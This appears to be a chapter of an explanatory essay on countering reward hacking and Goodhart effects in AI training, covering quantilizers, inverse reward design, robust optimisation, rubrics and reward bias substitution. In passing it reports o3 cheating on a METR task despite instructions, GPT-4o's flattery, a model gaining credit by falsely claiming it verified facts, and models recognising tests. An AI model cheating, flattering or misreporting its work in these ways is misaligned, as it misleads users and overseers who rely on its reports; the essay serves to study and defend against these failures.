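The engineers in the earlier cases mostly repaired a poor measure by adding better ones. AI developers can do that too, but they also have an option that BP and the car regulators lacked, which is to build a system that treats its stated objective as uncertain or stops short of maximising it.

### Repairs borrowed from engineering

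After Texas City, the oil industry began to track several process-safety indicators alongside the injury rate. Manheim calls this diversification and illustrates it with schools. A school scored only on reading and arithmetic is under pressure to drop science and art, and adding even a crude measure of those subjects reduces that pressure. But extra measures do not help if people can exploit them all in the same way, as pupils can by cheating on tests.

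The AI counterpart is to score each answer with several reward models, or for several qualities. This reduces effort substitution if the signals cover different parts of the goal, and it reduces random error if they make different mistakes. But reward models trained on similar judgements tend to share their mistakes. In a chatbot experiment described below, a group of reward models raised the true score by less than half as much as a more cautious training method did. Adding signals can also do harm. OpenAI believes that adding user ratings for GPT-4o helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery.

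Road tests and fuel monitors caught what laboratory emissions tests missed. The equivalent for a chatbot is to keep checking its behaviour after release. Manheim recommends setting dates in advance for reviewing a metric, because behaviour changes and a good metric can become a poor one. ChatGPT's users pointed out GPT-4o's flattery within two days, but by then many people had received flattering advice. Trying a new version with volunteers first takes longer but exposes fewer people to its faults. Both approaches are poor at finding faults that users like.

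Regulators also made emissions tests less predictable. Manheim discusses keeping a metric secret, giving its parts random weights, and choosing it only after people have acted. All three make gaming harder, but people may find them unfair, and a metric becomes less secret as people work out what it measures. A secret metric therefore works best if its owner uses it once and then replaces it. Fairness matters less when an AI model is being tested, but writing new tests still costs money. SpecBench's hidden tests exposed large gaps that the visible ones had missed. They would become less useful if a developer repeatedly used the hidden scores to choose between versions of a model. Secrecy also does not prevent a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

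Independent assessors can catch errors that a developer has a reason to overlook, as METR did when it criticised parts of the reasoning in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Their judgement is what Manheim calls a soft metric. Programmers who rate each other's work can spot sloppy code that a count of lines would reward, but rating takes time, and people may try to please the raters instead of doing better work. Chatbots trained on human approval may likewise learn to please raters instead of giving better answers.

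Manheim also suggests using some measurements only for diagnosis, with no reward attached. A manager might use performance figures to decide who needs help instead of who gets a bonus. METR's preference for repairing a faulty test over penalising the model follows the same logic. The drawback is that a measurement used this way gives no one an incentive to improve.

### Reading a reward as evidence

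A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the reward as evidence about the goal, and as good evidence only in those situations. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks about lava, so the reward does not penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

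Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

P(proxy | goal) = exp(β × V) / Z.

V is how well a robot following that proxy would do in training, as judged by the goal. β is how competent the designer is assumed to be, and Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the proxies that the designer could have chosen. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

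P(goal | proxy) ∝ P(goal) × exp(β × V) / Z.

Suppose the training map offers a dirt path and an equally long grass path. The designer can choose a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it across the grass, and chooses the first. With β = 1, a designer would make this choice 88% of the time if crossing the grass does 2 units of harm, 50% if it makes no difference, and 12% if it does 2 units of good. After seeing the choice, a robot that initially considered these three possibilities equally likely would give them probabilities of 59%, 33% and 8%.

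The designer's choice provides no such information about lava. The training map has no lava, so the designer's choice would be equally likely whatever lava was worth, and the robot stays as uncertain as before. Suppose the robot then has to choose between a 5-step route with one square of lava and a 9-step detour. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the lava square could be worth +20, 0 or −20.

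| Value of the lava square | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| −20 | −25 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −25 | −9 |

Uncertainty alone does not protect the robot, because one that maximises average reward still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it takes the detour. This kind of planning needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one solution, which is to compare each state's reward with that of some baseline.

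In simulations, robots using this method avoided lava much better than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training gave different readings for lava, one registering it as a target and the other as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. All methods did worse when a classifier first had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

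Inverse reward design mainly addresses extremal Goodhart, where a system moves beyond the conditions in which anyone checked the proxy. A drawback is that the robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem.

The method also cannot find a goal if nothing on its list of possible goals resembles it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this list can differ from the set of proxies a designer could write down, as long as the probabilities can feasibly be calculated. Calculating them takes a lot of computation even in small simulated worlds, because the robot has to work out how it would behave under different rewards.

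This method has a more basic problem with mistakes that already affect behaviour in training. If a developer rewards approval and the model flatters people throughout training, the method would treat the flattery as evidence that the developer wants it.

### Choosing from the top tenth of ordinary actions

Manheim also suggests limiting maximisation. Salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a fixed target have less reason to pester customers than those who earn more with every sale. But a limit can also become a target. Manheim cites airlines that had to log their crews' duty hours and then tried to schedule people as close to the legal maximum as possible.

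Early stopping and the penalty on drifting from the starting model limit optimisation during training. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015, limits it when the system chooses an action. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely each one is. The system ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top share q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability.

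Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that limits the harm. If D(a) is an action's probability in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by the harm that each action does, h(a), and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

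With a top 10% rule, q is 0.1, so on average the system does at most ten times as much harm as someone acting normally. This holds even if the proxy doesn't measure the harm at all.

For example, suppose a system trades shares with profit as its proxy, and one in 10,000 ordinary trading plans would crash the market and cost other people $1 billion, while the rest do no harm. The expected harm of an ordinary plan is $100,000. If the plan that causes the crash is also the most profitable, a system that maximises profit will choose it every time. Under a top 10% rule, the system's chance of choosing it is at most one in 1,000, and the expected harm is at most $1 million. The table assumes that profits follow a bell curve.

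| Share of plans kept | Average profit, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Maximum expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | $100,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | $1 million |
| 1% | 2.67 | $10 million |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | $100 million |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | $1 billion |

Each tenfold cut adds less profit than the one before but multiplies the possible harm by ten, until at 0.01% the system could choose the crash every time.

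A quantilizer also limits how likely the nonsense string from the earlier example can become. Training could make that string 10,000 times as likely despite the drift penalty, while a quantilizer with a top 10% rule could make it at most ten times as likely. Best-of-n sampling similarly makes any answer at most n times as likely, but that limit offers little protection when n is 60,000.

The protection is weaker when a disaster takes several steps. If it requires three particular actions in a row and the system applies a top 10% rule to each action separately, the sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Applying the rule once to the whole plan avoids this, but developers then need a base distribution of whole plans.

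In practice, people seldom know the expected harm of ordinary actions, and may know only that those actions turn out acceptably on average. Carey shows that this knowledge is enough for a useful guarantee if the proxy can underrate an action by only a limited amount. Without such a limit, a few excellent actions may offset some terrible ones in the average, and the top 10% by proxy score may include the terrible actions but not the excellent ones. Copying ordinary behaviour is then the only strategy with a guarantee.

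Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recordings of people playing them. In one, the proxy was how far a simulated figure leaned forward, and an agent that maximised it fell over instead of moving along. Quantilizers got better true scores than maximising agents in all three games. But they did somewhat worse than copying the human players in two of the games, and in the leaning game only the strictest quantilizer, which kept the top 1%, clearly beat copying.

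Quantilizers protect against extremal Goodhart and against rare, very large errors in the proxy, but they do little about harm that is already common. Putting off maintenance was normal at Texas City, so a quantilizer that used injury rate to choose among the managers' usual decisions could have put it off too.

### Training against every plausible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference system whose behaviour the developer already knows. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r across that behaviour. Many different rewards fit this assumption, including some that depend on things nobody has measured. The method trains a new system to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards gives it the lowest score.

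This sounds impossible to calculate, but the worst case has an exact formula. Compared with the reference system, the true reward changes by at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

P is how far training has raised the proxy, and both P and the result are in standard deviations under the reference system. χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much behaviour has changed. It is the average of (r − 1)² over the reference system's behaviour, where r is how often the new system takes an action in a given situation divided by how often the reference system did.

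The first term is the benefit expected from the correlation. The second is the largest loss that could come from the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy, and it grows when behaviour changes more than the rise in the proxy requires. If r is 0.6, a system that raises the proxy by 1 with a χ² of 1.25 is sure to gain at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 in true reward. A system that raises the proxy by 2 with a χ² of 13 could lose as much as 1.2, because 1.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2. This method would therefore select the first system, although ordinary training would select the second for its higher proxy score.

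Liu and colleagues compared their method with an older one from *Correlated Proxies*. The older method also penalises changes in behaviour but does not train against the worst reward. They tested both methods in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and on a chatbot whose true score came from a much larger reward model than its proxy score did. Higher true scores are better in every row.

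| Test | Reference system | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The new method beat the reference system in all five tests, while the older method made pandemic policy worse. But the older method outperformed the new one in three tests, so caution reduces performance when the proxy is reasonably good. The comparison slightly favours the older method because its settings were chosen partly using the true score, which a real developer would not have. In the chatbot test, a group of reward models scored only 16.12. The new method's worst case in that test was −0.10 standard deviations, much better than the older method's −1.84.

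The main difficulty is that developers do not know r. In the tomato test, the new method scored between 6.65 and 8.24 with r set from 0.2 to 0.6, but about 1 or less with r at 0.1 or at 0.7 and above. The reference system scored 5.96. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating r from a sample of cases where the true reward is known.

Like a quantilizer, this method protects against extremal Goodhart, and it also covers parts of the goal that the proxy omits. Its guarantee applies only if the system never does anything the reference system would not do and the estimate of r is right, so it does not protect against a developer who misjudges how good the proxy is.

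### Written specifications and rubrics

Developers can also describe what they want in words. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long documents about how a model should behave, including when two aims conflict. A rubric is a shorter list of what a good answer to a particular request should contain. During training, a grader model checks an answer against each item and adds up the points.

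For a message about sudden chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A warm, reassuring answer that never mentions emergency care could get at most 5 out of 10, even if people liked it. Such a rubric reduces causal Goodhart because it rewards things that help the user rather than features that tend to accompany good answers, such as length. Developers can also read and correct a rubric, which they cannot easily do with the parameters of a reward model.

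A rubric still leaves things out. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their method that treats the goal as a weighted sum of known features, which is also how a rubric score works. This version had the best worst-case results when the goal depended only on the features used in training. Its performance declined when they judged it on features missing from training, while the general version's performance hardly changed.

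Even with a complete rubric, the grader's score is still a proxy for whether a response meets it. Suppose an item gives one point for checking the facts. A model that checks them gets the point 80% of the time, because the checking is not always visible to the grader, while a model that just writes "I have verified this" gets it 90% of the time. Training will then favour the empty claim over actual checking.

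One precaution is to use different graders for training and evaluation. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses the smaller model GPT-5-mini for the training reward because it is more efficient, and GPT-5 for most of the checking on held-out examples. This can reveal answers that fool only the smaller model, but it will miss any weakness the two models share. Similarly, a second reviewer added little to the Nimrod safety case because it trusted the first.

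Evidence on whether models follow written instructions is mixed. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 kept cheating on a METR task despite clear instructions. In Hoang's 2026 chess games, however, a short definition stopped Astra from using an engine. Both models had already been trained, but Anthropic's experiment in giving models permission to cheat suggests that wording also matters during training.

### Automated work on ten measured failures

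AI systems can do much of the work of reducing a failure once there is a good way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on several safety benchmarks at once, and tried to preserve the model's general abilities.

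The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that 28 experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks, developed methods that did worse. For deception, it reports that the agents closed 85% of the "safety gap" and the researchers closed 20%. The agents could test and revise their ideas repeatedly, so part of their advantage may come from having more attempts. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

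Searching for methods that raise benchmark scores puts those benchmarks under strong optimisation pressure, so the gains could have been another case of a proxy improving without the thing it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues checked for this by testing the best methods on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods worked in all three settings, which is good evidence that the agents reduced the failures themselves and did not just learn the tests. It does not rule out new kinds of failure that none of the tests covered.

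Such work can be fairly cheap. In an earlier study by Anthropic, nine agents worked on a training problem for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means a method works as well as training on correct labels.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-characterised failures. Agents can work quickly on a failure that already has a benchmark, but somebody first has to notice the failure and find a way to measure it.

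### What happens to failures nobody measures

Correcting one measured fault can create another. Reward models often favour long answers, so developers may subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small open language model and then measured qualities the penalty was not meant to change.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
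|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Models trained without the penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to score answers that express no doubt as confident. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only answer length and a multiple-choice test would have considered the fix a success.

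Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It resembles effort substitution, but the pressure moves from a fault the developer has started to penalise to one the reward still favours. The pressure might also move to flattery. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage them. But flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

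Developers often test a correction to a reward by applying the new reward to a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated this way can always distinguish a real repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. A model trained on the corrected reward will write different answers, which depend partly on the model that training started from. Repeating Volkswagen's laboratory test had the same limitation, because the cars polluted more on the road. The proof covers rubric scores as well as reward models.

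The remedy is also similar to a road test. Developers should optimise against the corrected reward, examine the resulting answers, and track other likely faults as well as the one they meant to fix. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and starting from at least two different models. This takes more work than scoring a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies, and none reported enough to show that a correction had worked without side effects.

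Even this procedure can rule out substitution only among the listed qualities. To find other faults, someone has to examine a model's behaviour without knowing in advance what to look for, as OpenAI's testers did when they felt that GPT-4o was slightly off.
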